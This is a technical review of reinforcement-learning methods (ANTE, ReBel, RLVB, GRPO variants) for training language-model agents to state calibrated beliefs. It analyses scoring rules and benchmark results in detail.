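Both proper rules give the same report the best score, but they rank the others differently. Reports of 0.5 and 0.9 are equally bad under the Brier score, while 0.9 is clearly worse under the logarithmic score. A single false claim made with certainty has a logarithmic score of negative infinity, so trainers limit the range of forecasts. Turtel and colleagues clip every forecast to between 0.001 and 0.999 before scoring it, which makes the worst possible score about −6.9.

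The cost of a wrong report is the gap between its average reward and that of an honest report. For the Brier score this is the squared distance (q − p)². For the logarithmic score it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

If the true probability of an event is 0.7, reporting 0.9 raises the expected penalty by 0.04 under the Brier score and by 0.15 under the logarithmic score. The increase under the logarithmic score is the divergence between the true and reported probabilities, and Ge and colleagues use this to justify how ANTE trains its forecasts. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual result of the command. As long as the agent's behaviour doesn't change the chances of each result, reducing the average loss can only mean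 reducing the divergence. The agent writes a single word such as "pass", but the score applies to the probability with which it would write that word.

Even an honest agent loses something when it is uncertain. Under the Brier score, it loses 0.25 on average when it reports 50% and 0.09 when it reports 90%. A proper scoring rule therefore gives the agent a reason to find out more as well as to report honestly what it knows.

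This also shows how a verifier that knows only the truth can train an agent towards what its evidence supports. In the four-cup task, an agent that has lifted cups 1 and 3 and gives cup 4 a probability of 1/2 always earns −0.25. An agent that is certain of cup 4 earns 0 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, which are equally likely, so it averages −0.50. The uncertain agent now earns more on average, and the trainer did not have to compute the exact posterior.

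In a single case, an honest agent can still score worse than an overconfident one through luck. If the key is in box 4, an agent that honestly gave that box one chance in three scores −0.44, while an agent that claimed certainty scores 0. This is true of every strictly proper rule, because certainty must be the best report for a claim that is sure to be true, and so must score highest whenever a claim turns out to be true. Over many cases, the honest agent does better, averaging −0.22 against −0.67.

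### Trusting, abstaining and tolerating small errors

An agent trained with ANTE states no probability, only "trust" or "abstain". When a check gives a conclusive result, the agent earns α if it trusted a correct forecast, pays γ if it trusted a wrong one, and pays a smaller fixed amount κ if it abstained. If the forecast is right with probability q, trusting earns qα − (1 − q)γ on average. Ge and colleagues choose a target accuracy q* and set

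$$\gamma = \alpha\,\frac{q^*}{1-q^*}$$

so that trusting has a positive average reward only above the target. With α = 1 and a target of 0.8, the penalty γ is 4. At exactly 80%, the agent gains 0.8 and loses 0.2 × 4, which cancel.

Abstaining is also penalized, so the agent compares the expected score for trusting with −κ rather than with zero. If κ is 0.5, trusting is better when q − 4(1 − q) is above −0.5, meaning q is above 0.70. In general, the break-even point is q* − κ/(α + γ). Ge and colleagues deliberately put it below the target. Their agent first learned to write beliefs from examples in which it abstains before every test, and the lower break-even point lets it drop this habit before its forecasts are good enough to reach the target.

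With the values used in training on software repositories (0.05, 0.0625 and 0.02), the target is about 56% and the break-even point is about 38%. If a test could only pass or fail, the likelier result would always have a chance of at least 50%, so an agent that forecast it would never have a reason to abstain. The agent may still have a reason to abstain because it must also correctly forecast whether the command will exit cleanly. A correct forecast of a failed test with an unclean exit earns nothing, so an agent should trust such a forecast only above 68%. The low break-even point may partly explain why the share of trusted forecasts doubled during training.

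A decision to trust shows only that the agent's confidence is above one threshold, but scoring the agent at every threshold recovers its full probability. Suppose that for each threshold c between 0 and 1, the agent gets a penalty of c if it reported more than c and the claim is false, and 1 − c if it reported less than c and the claim is true. If the agent's probability that the claim is true is p, its expected penalty at each threshold is lower if it reports more than c when p is above c, and less than c when p is below. Reporting p therefore minimizes the expected total. If all thresholds count equally, the total penalty is half the Brier loss. Turtel and colleagues also use rules that weight some thresholds more than others. For example, Beta(8,8) puts most of the weight near 0.5, while Beta(2,8) puts it on low probabilities.

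A threshold can also apply to the size of the error. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EDIT*, train a language model to mark exam answers, where the hidden fact is the mark an examiner gave. After each step of the model's reasoning, they add the words that introduce the final mark and read the probability of each possible mark. The average of the marks, weighted by these probabilities, is the expected mark m̂. If the examiner's mark is m*, the maximum mark is M and the reasoning has T steps, the model receives

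$$-\frac{1}{M}\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\max\bigl(0,\;|\hat m_k-m^*|-\beta\bigr)$$

Errors smaller than β add no penalty, because Wu and colleagues think small changes in the belief may be useful exploration. They set β at 0.5 or 0.75 marks, depending on the subject. Suppose an answer deserves 4 out of 4, β is 0.75, and the expected mark over five steps is 3.5, 3.4, 2.5, 2.0 and 3.6. Only the errors at the third and fourth steps exceed β, by 0.75 and 1.25 marks. These excesses total 2 marks, so the penalty is 2/5 divided by 4, or 0.10, which training then multiplies by a weight of at most 0.3.

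This penalty is not a proper scoring rule. It depends only on the expected mark, so a belief split evenly between 0 and 4 marks gets the same penalty as one that puts all its probability on 2. The band also rewards hedging. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of deserving 1 mark and a 30% chance of deserving 0. When β is 0.5, an expected mark of 0.5 is never penalized, but the honest value of 0.7 is penalized if the right mark is 0. The method can therefore keep the belief close to the right mark without making it calibrated.

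The penalty seems to help with marking. Wu and colleagues trained the same starting model with and without it, three times each. On biology questions absent from training, the penalty raised agreement with examiners by 0.021 (95% interval 0.011 to 0.030), to 0.580 on a scale where 1 is perfect. On history questions agreement rose by 0.012, but the interval included zero. The biology result covers about 2,000 answers to only two questions. In a single run without the supervised stage that normally comes first, the penalty lowered agreement on these questions from 0.535 to 0.518. These comparisons test the whole penalty, not the band on its own.

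### Scoring an answer together with its confidence

In the examples with boxes, the claim is fixed and the agent chooses only how confident to be, but often an agent chooses the claim as well. Damani and colleagues consider a model that answers a question and states its confidence that the answer is correct. If the reward depends only on correctness, the model gets no more reward for admitting ignorance than for a wrong answer.

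Scoring only the confidence would create a new problem. A model could give an answer that is certain to be wrong, state a confidence of 0 and get a perfect Brier score. Damani and colleagues therefore add the two rewards. If y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the total is

$$R = y-(q-y)^2$$

If the answer is correct with probability p and the model honestly reports p, the average reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and reporting its true probability. An answer with a 70% chance of being correct earns 0.49 on average, while a deliberately wrong one earns 0.

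The logarithmic score does not work here. An answer with a 50% chance of being correct would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, which is worse than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer. The deliberately wrong answer earns more whenever the best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being correct. A larger reward for correctness lowers this threshold but never to zero, because when the chance of being correct is very small, the penalty for uncertainty exceeds any fixed multiple of that chance. Damani and colleagues prove that bounded scores, such as the Brier score, can avoid the problem. Wu and colleagues similarly keep the weight of their penalty low enough that reasoning that ends in the correct mark never earns less than reasoning that ends in a wrong one.

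Damani and colleagues tested the combined reward on a 7-billion-parameter model. They trained it on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from two paragraphs, and removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. To measure calibration, they sorted the answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between each group's confidence and accuracy. A perfect score on this measure, called the expected calibration error, is 0.

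| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, with a separate model to judge confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness plus Brier reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The combined reward greatly improved calibration while barely reducing accuracy. Prompting alone was not enough, since a model trained only on correctness still had a calibration error of 0.34 when asked to reason about its uncertainty. The advantage over a separate confidence model is less clear. On mathematics problems, both had a calibration error of 0.10, and the separate model was better at distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones. On unfamiliar datasets, the model trained with the combined reward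 still had a large error of 0.21, and it sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be correct.

### How dividing by the standard deviation causes overconfidence

Under a proper scoring rule, honest reports earn the highest average reward. But GRPO does not quite maximise the average reward, because it divides each group's advantages by the standard deviation of that group's rewards. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that this division can make a model extremely overconfident even when the reward is a proper score.

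Suppose again that a claim is true with probability 0.7, and that the model samples three forecasts: 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. All three are scored against the same outcome. The table shows each forecast's advantage under the logarithmic reward for both outcomes, and the average over the two.

| Forecast | If true | If false | Average | If true, divided | If false, divided | Average, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
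| 0.6 | −0.15 | +0.33 | −0.005 | −1.25 | +1.15 | −0.53 |
| 0.7 | +0.01 | +0.04 | +0.017 | +0.06 | +0.14 | +0.08 |
| 0.8 | +0.14 | −0.37 | −0.012 | +1.19 | −1.29 | +0.45 |

Without the division, the honest forecast of 0.7 has the highest average advantage. A forecast of 0.8 gains a little when the claim is true but loses much more when it is false, which outweighs the loss being less frequent. The standard deviation of the rewards is also larger when the claim is false, at 0.28 against 0.12. Dividing by these standard deviations makes the gain and the loss about equal in size. Since the gain comes more often, training then favours 0.8.

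As the forecasts rise, the rewards for a false claim spread out even more compared with those for a true one. The division then reduces the penalty for overconfidence further, and the forecasts keep rising. Bereket and Leskovec write the average advantage as approximately

$$\frac{p\,\bigl(r(q,1)-\mu_1\bigr)}{\sigma_1}+\frac{(1-p)\,\bigl(r(q,0)-\mu_0\bigr)}{\sigma_0}$$

where r is the reward, μ is the average reward in the group and σ is its typical standard deviation, with subscript 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. If the two standard deviations were equal, the division would do no harm.

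When a group has only two forecasts and they differ, their advantages are always +1 and −1, whichever proper score the trainer uses. The higher forecast gets +1 whenever the claim is true, which is 70% of the time here. This is equivalent to counting agreements, so the agent again learns to claim certainty in whichever outcome is more likely.

In their first experiment, Bereket and Leskovec used a very simple model that chose one of 99 probabilities for each of 20 categories of question. The answers were random, with a fixed chance of "yes" in each category. After training with GRPO, the model chose 0.99 whenever the true chance was above one half and 0.01 whenever it was below. Its calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.002 when they left out GRPO's division. The second experiment trained a 4-billion-parameter language model to predict whether reducing a gene's activity would strongly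 affect a cell. The calibration error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. PPO, which does not use this division, reached 0.038.

Accuracy hardly changed because it depends only on whether a forecast is above or below one half. It was 75% in the first experiment and 67% or 68% in the second, so a trainer who monitored accuracy alone would miss the problem. In the second experiment, the GRPO model's reward on validation questions began falling early, but Bereket and Leskovec evaluated the model at the same late point as the others to see where it would end up. Stopping earlier might have given a milder result. They trained only with the logarithmic reward, though they found the same bias for the Brier score in their analysis. With the Brier score, the three forecasts in the example would have average advantages of −0.54, +0.11 and +0.43 after division.

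The division matters only when the same question can have different outcomes, so it may do little harm in mathematics, where an answer is either correct or not. It is more likely to matter for an agent that cannot see part of its world, because the same evidence can often precede different observations. ANTE avoids the bias in its forecasts by training them directly on the logarithmic loss, without comparing attempts.

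### Five proper rules and one model

Turtel and colleagues leave out the division for this reason. They also leave out GRPO's penalty for moving away from a reference model, which would make the agent balance honest forecasting against staying close to that model. Without these two distortions, they can compare proper rules. They trained GPT-OSS-120B separately with each of five rules on 7,076 questions about news events and tested it on 965 others, of which 28.5% resolved as "yes". The spherical score in the table is a third standard proper rule. The ranking score is the chance that an event that happened received a higher forecast than one that did not.

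| Training reward | Logarithmic score (higher is better) | Brier loss (lower is better) | Calibration error | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | −0.513 | 0.1653 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | −0.519 | 0.1648 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | −0.527 | 0.1680 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | −0.522 | 0.1677 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | −0.554 | 0.1731 | 0.095 | 0.737 |
| No training | −0.559 | 0.1861 | 0.110 | 0.725 |

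For comparison, always forecasting 28.5% would give a Brier loss of 0.204 and a calibration error of zero. Calibration alone is therefore a poor measure of a belief, because a forecaster can have no calibration error without distinguishing events that will happen from those that won't.

The same report scores best under all five rules, but no model gives that report on every question. Which errors remain depends partly on how much each rule penalises them. Beta(8,8) had the weakest result, which fits this explanation. Under that rule, the penalty for reporting 10% for an event with a 5% chance is only about a thousandth of what it would be if all thresholds counted equally. Training with it therefore did little to correct errors in low probabilities, and most of the events in the questions did not happen.

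The differences between the other rules may be due to chance, because the main comparison has only one training run per rule. When Turtel and colleagues trained three more models with the logarithmic reward and three more with the Brier reward, the Brier reward's small lead in Brier loss disappeared. The average loss was 0.1662 with the Brier reward and 0.1651 with the logarithmic one, and individual runs with the Brier reward ranged from 0.1635 to 0.1682. The average ranking scores were identical. The logarithmic reward still gave better calibration, with an error of 0.043 compared with 0.066 for the Brier reward.

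The rules also led to different amounts of reasoning, from about 360 tokens per answer with the spherical score to about 2,700 with Beta(8,8), so the comparison does not control for computing effort. Three of the five authors, including Turtel, work at Lightning Rod Labs, whose software produced the questions.

One difference between the logarithmic and Brier rewards persisted across the repeated runs. Turtel and colleagues used a statistical model to divide forecasting errors into bias (forecasts that are too high or too low overall), lack of information about the outcome, and noise (variation unrelated to the outcome). They estimated that models trained with the Brier reward used more information, while those trained with the logarithmic reward had less bias and noise. If these estimates are right, the logarithmic reward may suit an agent that has to act on a single forecast, and the Brier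 reward may suit one that can average several forecasts before acting.

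## How the score changes what the agent learns

A score for a belief affects the agent only once training turns it into an advantage, the number used to make an output more or less likely. A method must choose what to compare each step with and which of the agent's words receive the credit. ReBel, ANTE and RLVB make these choices so differently that they train different things.

### ReBel compares steps with the same belief

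At every step, a ReBel agent writes its belief, then a few sentences of reasoning, then its action. A language model generates each word based on the words before it, so this order lets the belief influence the action. Small models don't produce the format reliably, so Tang and colleagues first trained theirs to imitate expert episodes, 390 from ALFWorld and 500 from WebShop, a simulated online shop. During reinforcement learning, the agent receives a penalty of 0.1 for an output in the wrong format.

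The reward at each step is the task's own reward plus the consistency reward, the share of checkable claims that agree with the next observation:

$$r_t^{\text{tot}} = r_t^{\text{env}} + \eta\, r_t^{\text{cons}}$$

The weight η sets how much the consistency reward counts, and Tang and colleagues do not give its value. Each step's return is the sum of its own reward and all later ones, with every step of delay multiplying a reward by 0.95. A reward ten steps away therefore counts for about 60% of its size. (An appendix defines the return from consistency rewards alone, over a limited number of steps.)

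A step's return alone is weak evidence of how good the agent's action was, since a step just before the end of an easy task will have a high return whatever the agent does. GiGPO, an earlier method, compares steps that different attempts took from the same observed state. In a large, partly hidden world, two attempts rarely reach the same state, so many steps have no match. ReBel instead compares steps at which the agent held the same belief, meaning it gave every predicate the same value.

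Tang and colleagues estimate that if N steps are spread evenly over M possible groups, a step's group has about 1 + (N − 1)/M members. Sixteen attempts of ten steps each give 160 steps. If there are 10,000 possible states, grouping these steps by state gives an average group of 1.02 members. Three predicates that can each be true, false or unknown allow only 27 beliefs, so grouping by belief gives an average of 6.9 members. But ten such predicates allow 59,049 beliefs, more than the number of states in this example. Grouping by belief therefore works only if the list of predicates is short or the agents use few of the possible combinations. The agents in the experiments apparently used few, because single-member groups stayed rare and the average group grew during training.

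ReBel computes the step advantage within each group the way GRPO does for whole episodes, by subtracting the group's mean return and dividing by the standard deviation. A step alone in its group has a step advantage of 0. ReBel then adds half of the step advantage to the GRPO advantage for the whole episode and applies the total to everything the agent wrote at that step.

### A group of three steps

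Suppose the key is in box 4, and three attempts start the same way. Each agent believes the key is in box 2, opens it, finds it empty, and then states that the key is in box 3. After that they differ:

- In attempt A, the agent opens box 3, finds it empty, changes its belief to box 4 and gets the key.
- In attempt B, it opens box 3, finds it empty, goes back to believing in box 2 and opens that again.
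- In attempt C, it opens box 4 despite its stated belief and gets the key.

To keep the arithmetic short, let η be 0.5 and let the verifier check only the claim about the opened box. The table shows the second step of each attempt, when all three agents believed box 3 was the right one.

| Attempt | Reward at this step | Reward at the next step | Return | Step advantage | Episode advantage | Total |
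|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.5 | 1.43 | +1.03 | +0.71 | +1.22 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.35 | −1.41 | −2.09 |
| C | 1 | – | 1.00 | +0.32 | +0.71 | +0.87 |

The mean return is 0.81 and the standard deviation is 0.60. GRPO would treat attempts A and C alike, because both ended with the key. ReBel scores A higher, because a later observation confirmed its revised belief. Without the consistency reward, C would have had a slightly higher return than A (1 versus 0.95), because it found the key one step sooner.

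The example also shows two oddities. First, the agent may have written exactly the same words at this step in attempts A and B, but the credit differs entirely because of the next step. Second, the extra credit for revising the belief well goes to the step before the revision. At the revision itself, A's agent is the only one whose belief is box 4, so its step advantage there is 0.

The three step advantages also add up to zero, as they must. All three agents had seen the same evidence and stated the same false belief, so together the step advantages make the statement "the key is in box 3" neither more nor less likely. They compare only what the agents did after stating the belief, without comparing the belief to a better one.

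ReBel can still teach an agent to drop a belief that an observation has refuted. At the third step of attempt B, the agent believes in box 2 again, so this step is grouped with the three opening steps, when the agents also believed in box 2 but had not yet looked. B's third step gets −0.97, and the three opening steps share +0.97. Training therefore makes the belief in box 2 less likely once the agent has seen that the box is empty. But the agent learns that box 4 was a better belief than box 3 on the same evidence mainly from the final reward, which the consistency reward was meant to supplement.

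### What the consistency reward added

Tang and colleagues tested one 1.5-billion-parameter model on WebShop and on 128 ALFWorld tasks not used in training. The table gives averages over three training runs, with standard deviations for the success rates.

| Training | ALFWorld success | WebShop success | WebShop average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.8% ± 3.6 | 56.8% ± 3.8 | 75.8 |
| GiGPO, with division by the standard deviation | 86.7% ± 1.7 | 65.0% ± 3.2 | 83.1 |
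| GiGPO, without it | 86.1% ± 4.7 | 67.4% ± 4.5 | 83.5 |
| ReBel | 93.2% ± 4.1 | 75.1% ± 2.7 | 79.8 |

On ALFWorld, ReBel beat GRPO by 20.4 percentage points but beat the better version of GiGPO by only 6.5. Its largest advantage over GiGPO was on tasks that involve placing two objects, where ReBel succeeded 96.5% of the time and GiGPO at best 79.5%. On the simplest tasks, which involve moving one object, GiGPO succeeded 96.0% of the time and ReBel 91.8%. On WebShop, ReBel completed more purchases than GiGPO but had a lower average score, which also gives credit for products that partly match the request.

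The other methods did not include the imitation stage, but this probably does not explain ReBel's lead. The model succeeded on only 3.6% of ALFWorld tasks after imitation alone, and GRPO training from that starting point raised this to 60.9%. ReBel also trained for fewer updates than the other methods (100 versus 150).

The ablation, which adds one part of the method at a time, is more informative about beliefs. Each version trained for 100 updates.

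| Version | ALFWorld success | Tasks solved out of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO after the imitation stage | 60.9% | 78 |
| The agent also writes its beliefs | 78.1% | 100 |
| Steps are also grouped by belief, with a step advantage | 93.0% | 119 |
| The agent also earns the consistency reward | 96.9% | 124 |

In ReBel, having the agent write down its belief added 17.2 points, and comparing steps with the same belief added another 14.9. Checking the belief against the next observation, which gives the method its name, added 3.9 points, or five tasks.

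Even this small gain is uncertain. Tang and colleagues report one score per version with no margin of error, and with 128 tasks the sampling error of such a difference is nearly 3 points, even without counting variation between training runs. The full method averaged 93.2% over its three runs in the main experiment, almost the same as the version without the consistency reward scored in the ablation. So the experiment gives good evidence that writing beliefs and grouping by them helps, but little evidence that rewarding their agreement with observations does.

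### ANTE trains the forecast separately

ANTE trains the words of its forecasts on the logarithmic loss described earlier, so it doesn't need to compare them with other attempts. The loss also affects how the model reasons before it forecasts.

The agent's decision to trust or abstain learns by comparison. Ge and colleagues add up the decision rewards from a step to the end of the attempt and call the sum W. They then gather all steps at which the agent made the same forecast, "pass" or "fail", in any of eight attempts at the same task. Let V be the average of W over this group, and let Q be the average over only those steps in the group where the agent also made the same decision. Before scaling, the step's extra credit is

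$$W-\tfrac{1}{2}(V+Q)$$

Subtracting the average of Q and V keeps half the difference in average credit between trusting and abstaining. Subtracting only Q would remove that difference, so the agent could not learn which was better, while subtracting only V would keep all of it. Including V also makes the comparison less noisy when Q comes from very few steps.

Ge and colleagues give an example with three attempts at one task, of which only the first succeeds. At four steps, the agent forecasts failure. The table shows the credit for these steps divided by 0.1125, the smallest divisor the method allows, which applies because the rewards are so close together.

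| Step | Decision | W | Step credit | Credit for the task result | Total advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt 1, first check | Abstain | +0.010 | +0.38 | +0.67 | +1.04 |
| Attempt 1, second check | Trust, correctly | +0.030 | +0.31 | +0.67 | +0.98 |
| Attempt 2, first check | Abstain | −0.103 | −0.62 | −0.33 | −0.96 |
| Attempt 3, first check | Trust, correctly | −0.013 | −0.07 | −0.33 | −0.40 |

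In attempt 3, the agent rightly trusts its forecast but still gets slightly negative step credit because it trusts a wrong forecast later in the attempt. Adding up later rewards, as ReBel also does, penalizes earlier steps for later mistakes they may not have caused.

An agent chooses its own comparison group when it writes a forecast, and Ge and colleagues show that this distorts the credit for the reasoning before the forecast. If forecasts of failure have a lower average W than forecasts of success, reasoning that leads to a forecast of failure is compared with a lower average and gets too much credit. The words of the forecast avoid this distortion because they are trained only on the prediction loss, not on the total advantage. ReBel's groups create the same problem for beliefs, and ReBel has no separate loss to correct it.

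To test the method, Ge and colleagues took 12,500 successful recorded episodes on 6,729 software tasks and wrote three versions of each, one with no summary or forecast, one with a summary of what had happened so far, and one with ANTE's full belief block. They trained a model on each version by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, using the same tasks. They then measured the share of issues each agent resolved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues.

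| Training | 7 billion parameters | 14 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No belief block | 24.4% | 41.8% | 51.0% |
| Summary only | 25.2% | 43.4% | 52.4% |
| Forecasts and prediction loss, without the step credit | 25.4% | 43.6% | 54.2% |
| Full ANTE | 27.2% | 46.2% | 57.2% |

At 32 billion parameters, forecasts and the prediction loss together added 3.2 points, and the decision reward with its step credit added another 3.0. After imitation alone, the agents resolved 45.8% of issues without forecasts and 46.4% with them, so writing forecasts seems to have helped little before reinforcement learning. But every version that wrote forecasts during reinforcement learning also trained on the results, so the 3.2 points could come from either the writing or the training.

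This experiment is better controlled than ReBel's because the agents trained on the same recorded work. The standard errors, 0.6 points for the agent without beliefs and 1.1 for full ANTE, come from running one trained model three times, so they don't include variation between training runs. Still, the step credit helped at all three sizes and added between 1.4 and 6.0 points on three sets of command-line tasks.

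ANTE also did better on eleven benchmarks outside its training, averaging 83.3% against 77.1% for the agent without beliefs. Some of these benchmarks consist of mathematics problems, where the model can see all the relevant information from the start. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, the score rose from 63.3% to 80.0%. Some of what the agent learned may therefore have little to do with forming beliefs about things it can't observe.

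### Training without scoring the stated belief

Some methods respond to bad beliefs without scoring them. T3, which Zou, Chen and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, stops a training attempt once the agent's belief has stalled. According to Ge and colleagues, the agent never writes the belief down, and T3 relies on indirect signs that progress has stopped.

Suppose an agent searching for a key looks in two sensible places, then opens the same empty box 28 times until it reaches the 30-step limit. If training gives every step the same advantage, the repeated openings supply most of the update. They would even gain credit if the agent eventually found the key. Ending the attempt when the agent seems stuck removes most of these openings. But the remaining steps still share one result, so ending early doesn't identify which of them led to the bad belief. If the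 signs of being stuck are misleading, it can also end an attempt that would have recovered.

RLVB scores the agent's action against a teacher that plans with the exact posterior, and ignores the agent's stated belief. The teacher values an answer by the logarithm of its probability of being right, with a small deduction for time spent and an adjustment for how often the agent's own answers are correct. It values another observation by the posterior it expects to have afterwards. The agent's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the teacher would choose the same action.

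In the four-cup task, lifting another cup scores about 0, while answering "cup 4" too early scores −7.42, which means the teacher would give that answer about six times in ten thousand. Sin and colleagues have the agent write several alternative turns from the same history. They then compare each turn's reward with the average of the others. If two of four turns lift a cup and two answer "cup 4", each lift gets 0 − (−4.95) = +4.95 and each answer gets −7.42 − (−2.47) = −4.95. The training doesn't need to sum rewards over later steps, because the teacher's probabilities already account for them.

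The belief line gets the same credit as the action that follows it. If the agent writes "Possible: cups 2, 4" and then lifts a cup, training makes both the line and the lift more likely. If it answers instead of lifting a cup, training makes the line and the answer less likely, even though the line was exact.

Sin and colleagues trained three vision-language models on HiddenGames, a set of seven tasks that includes the cups, and tested them on 756 new games. They also tested the models on two benchmarks that were not used in training. Pro-Worlds has 15 puzzles that the agent sees through a small moving window, and RoboQuest has simulated kitchen tasks. Each success rate in the table is an average over the three models.

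| Training | HiddenGames | Pro-Worlds | RoboQuest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, without a belief line | 24.7% | 17.4% | 34.7% |
| None, with a belief line | 28.8% | 20.9% | 38.4% |
| GRPO on the final result | 26.8% | 15.1% | 32.0% |
| PPO on the final result and judged beliefs | 30.9% | 20.4% | 49.1% |
| RLVB | 38.6% | 30.2% | 59.3% |

RLVB raised scores by 8.2 to 32.8 points over the untrained model without a belief line in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. When Sin and colleagues repeated the training with small changes, scores varied by up to 4 points, well below these gains.

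In the PPO row, a judging model checked the agent's claims against the true hidden state at every turn, but the agent's choice to look further or answer was rewarded only through the final result. RLVB beat this method in eight of nine cases, so rewarding the decision seems to have worked better here than rewarding the belief. However, RLVB also had better information, because its teacher had access to what the evidence supported at each step. The trained agents still perform far below the teacher, which solves 97.5% of HiddenGames and every Pro-Worlds game.

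### More accurate beliefs, better use of them, and success

An agent can become more successful without its beliefs becoming more accurate. It may learn to act on beliefs it already had, or it may learn something unrelated to its stated beliefs. The experiments measured different aspects of these changes.

| Method | Accuracy of stated beliefs | Action in line with stated beliefs | Task success |
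|---|---|---|---|
| ReBel | Not measured | Not measured | Higher |
| ANTE | Forecasts became more accurate | Tested by choosing actions from forecasts | Higher |
| RLVB | No consistent change over all turns | Much closer | Higher |

Tang and colleagues measured success, episode length and group size, but not how often the agent's beliefs were true. They claim that the consistency reward stops the agent from reaching the right action through imagined facts. They did not test this, and the agent in the mug episode succeeded while predicting groceries that were not there.

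ANTE reports that the share of correct forecasts on conclusive steps rose from 44% to 69% during reinforcement learning in its largest model. The agent also learned when to trust its forecasts, since the ones it trusted became more accurate and it abstained more often on uncertain steps. But 69% may be only slightly better than always forecasting a pass. In the recorded episodes used for imitation, 63% of the definite forecasts were passes, so an agent that always forecast a pass would have been right about 63% of the time there. The share of passes may have been different in the agent's own attempts, where it also depends on which checks the agent chose to run.

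Ge and colleagues tested whether these forecasts were useful by using them to select the agent's actions. Whenever the agent abstained or forecast a failure, it proposed three alternatives, and the system ran whichever command had the best forecast. Success rose by 1.4 points for the smallest model, 2.4 for the middle one and 0.6 (three issues) for the largest. The forecasts therefore contain some useful information, but because the system used them to choose the commands, the test doesn't show how closely the agent follows its forecasts when it chooses for itself.

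For RLVB, Sin and colleagues replayed the test episodes and compared each belief line with the exact posterior. Before training, agents answered on 3% to 68% of the turns where the evidence was insufficient and their own belief line still named several answers. After training, they did so on 0.1% to 2.2% of such turns.

Their belief lines did not improve in the same way. The table shows how often the line listed exactly the answers the evidence still allowed.

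| Model | HiddenGames, before and after | Pro-Worlds, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 47.8% → 60.3% | 82.4% → 75.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 46.8% → 41.0% | 77.1% → 69.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 48.4% → 45.5% | 75.7% → 70.8% |

The one increase came mostly from lines that had been unreadable. Unreadable lines fell from 29.5% of turns to 1.3%. On RoboQuest, where language models had to judge the lines, two models improved and the third hardly changed.

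These figures slightly understate how well the trained agents do, because those agents keep going for longer and face situations that the untrained ones rarely reach. When Sin and colleagues compared agents in the same situations, with several answers still open, the trained agents' lines were exact more often in all nine comparisons. The trained agents were less likely to name a single answer too early, but more likely to keep several answers open after the evidence had ruled out all but one, which cancels some of the gain.

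To find out why success rose, Sin and colleagues grouped episodes by how much evidence the agent had when it answered. They then split the gain into the part due to answering with more evidence and the part due to answering better with the same evidence.

| Benchmark | From having more evidence | From better answers on the same evidence |
|---|---|---|
| HiddenGames | +26.7 points | −8.5 points |
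| Pro-Worlds | +15.8 points | −2.8 points |
| RoboQuest | +31.8 points | +0.3 points |

The trained agents succeeded more often because they kept looking. Each look gave them about as much information as before training, and they chose the most useful next step only slightly more often than untrained agents did (in 40% of HiddenGames situations, compared with 37%). They also still misread what they saw, and a third of their answers in HiddenGames were wrong even when the evidence was enough to settle the answer.

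Sin and colleagues tested whether rewarding the belief line as well would fix this. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B with an added reward term that compares the line with the exact posterior. The first two trained versions below used the same smaller set of training histories and differ only in this term. The last version rewarded only the belief, and it also dropped a rule that denies positive credit to actions the teacher rejects.

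| What training rewarded | HiddenGames success | Pro-Worlds success | RoboQuest success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untrained, with a belief line) | 24.5% | 18.2% | 34.0% |
| The action | 35.3% | 23.9% | 55.5% |
| The action and the belief | 35.9% | 21.7% | 45.8% |
| The belief | 24.6% | 14.6% | 19.7% |

The belief term improved the beliefs. The share of exact lines rose from 39% to 57% on HiddenGames and from 60% to 82% on Pro-Worlds. But success hardly changed on these two benchmarks and fell by almost ten points on RoboQuest. Each version had one training run, and only the RoboQuest difference is clearly larger than the usual variation between runs.

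Training with the belief term made the agent follow its line almost without exception, even when the line was too confident. On HiddenGames turns where the line named a single answer, the agent trained with the term gave an answer 98% of the time if the evidence allowed only one, and 95% of the time if it still allowed several. Without the term, the figures were 83% and 44%. The agent trained without the term often kept looking when its line was wrong, so its choice of action must have reflected some doubt that the line left out.

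Rewarding only the belief fails because it can also reinforce guessing. If the agent correctly writes that cups 2 and 4 are both possible and then guesses cup 4, the belief earns a nearly full score, and training reinforces both the belief and the guess.

More accurate beliefs may still help. In these experiments the agents could reread all their past observations at every turn, so a bad belief line harmed them less than it would harm a ReBel agent, which has its previous belief in place of its older observations. Accuracy should matter more when the belief is an agent's only memory. Comparing the true state of the household with the beliefs of a ReBel agent trained without the consistency reward would be a good test, but Tang and colleagues report only that version's success rate.

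## When verification comes late

In most of the examples so far, the next observation showed whether the claim was true, but verification can take much longer. An agent may decide at its first step that the key fits the door at the end of the corridor, but not try the key until step 20. A forecaster who gives a merger a 70% chance may learn only months later whether the companies merged.

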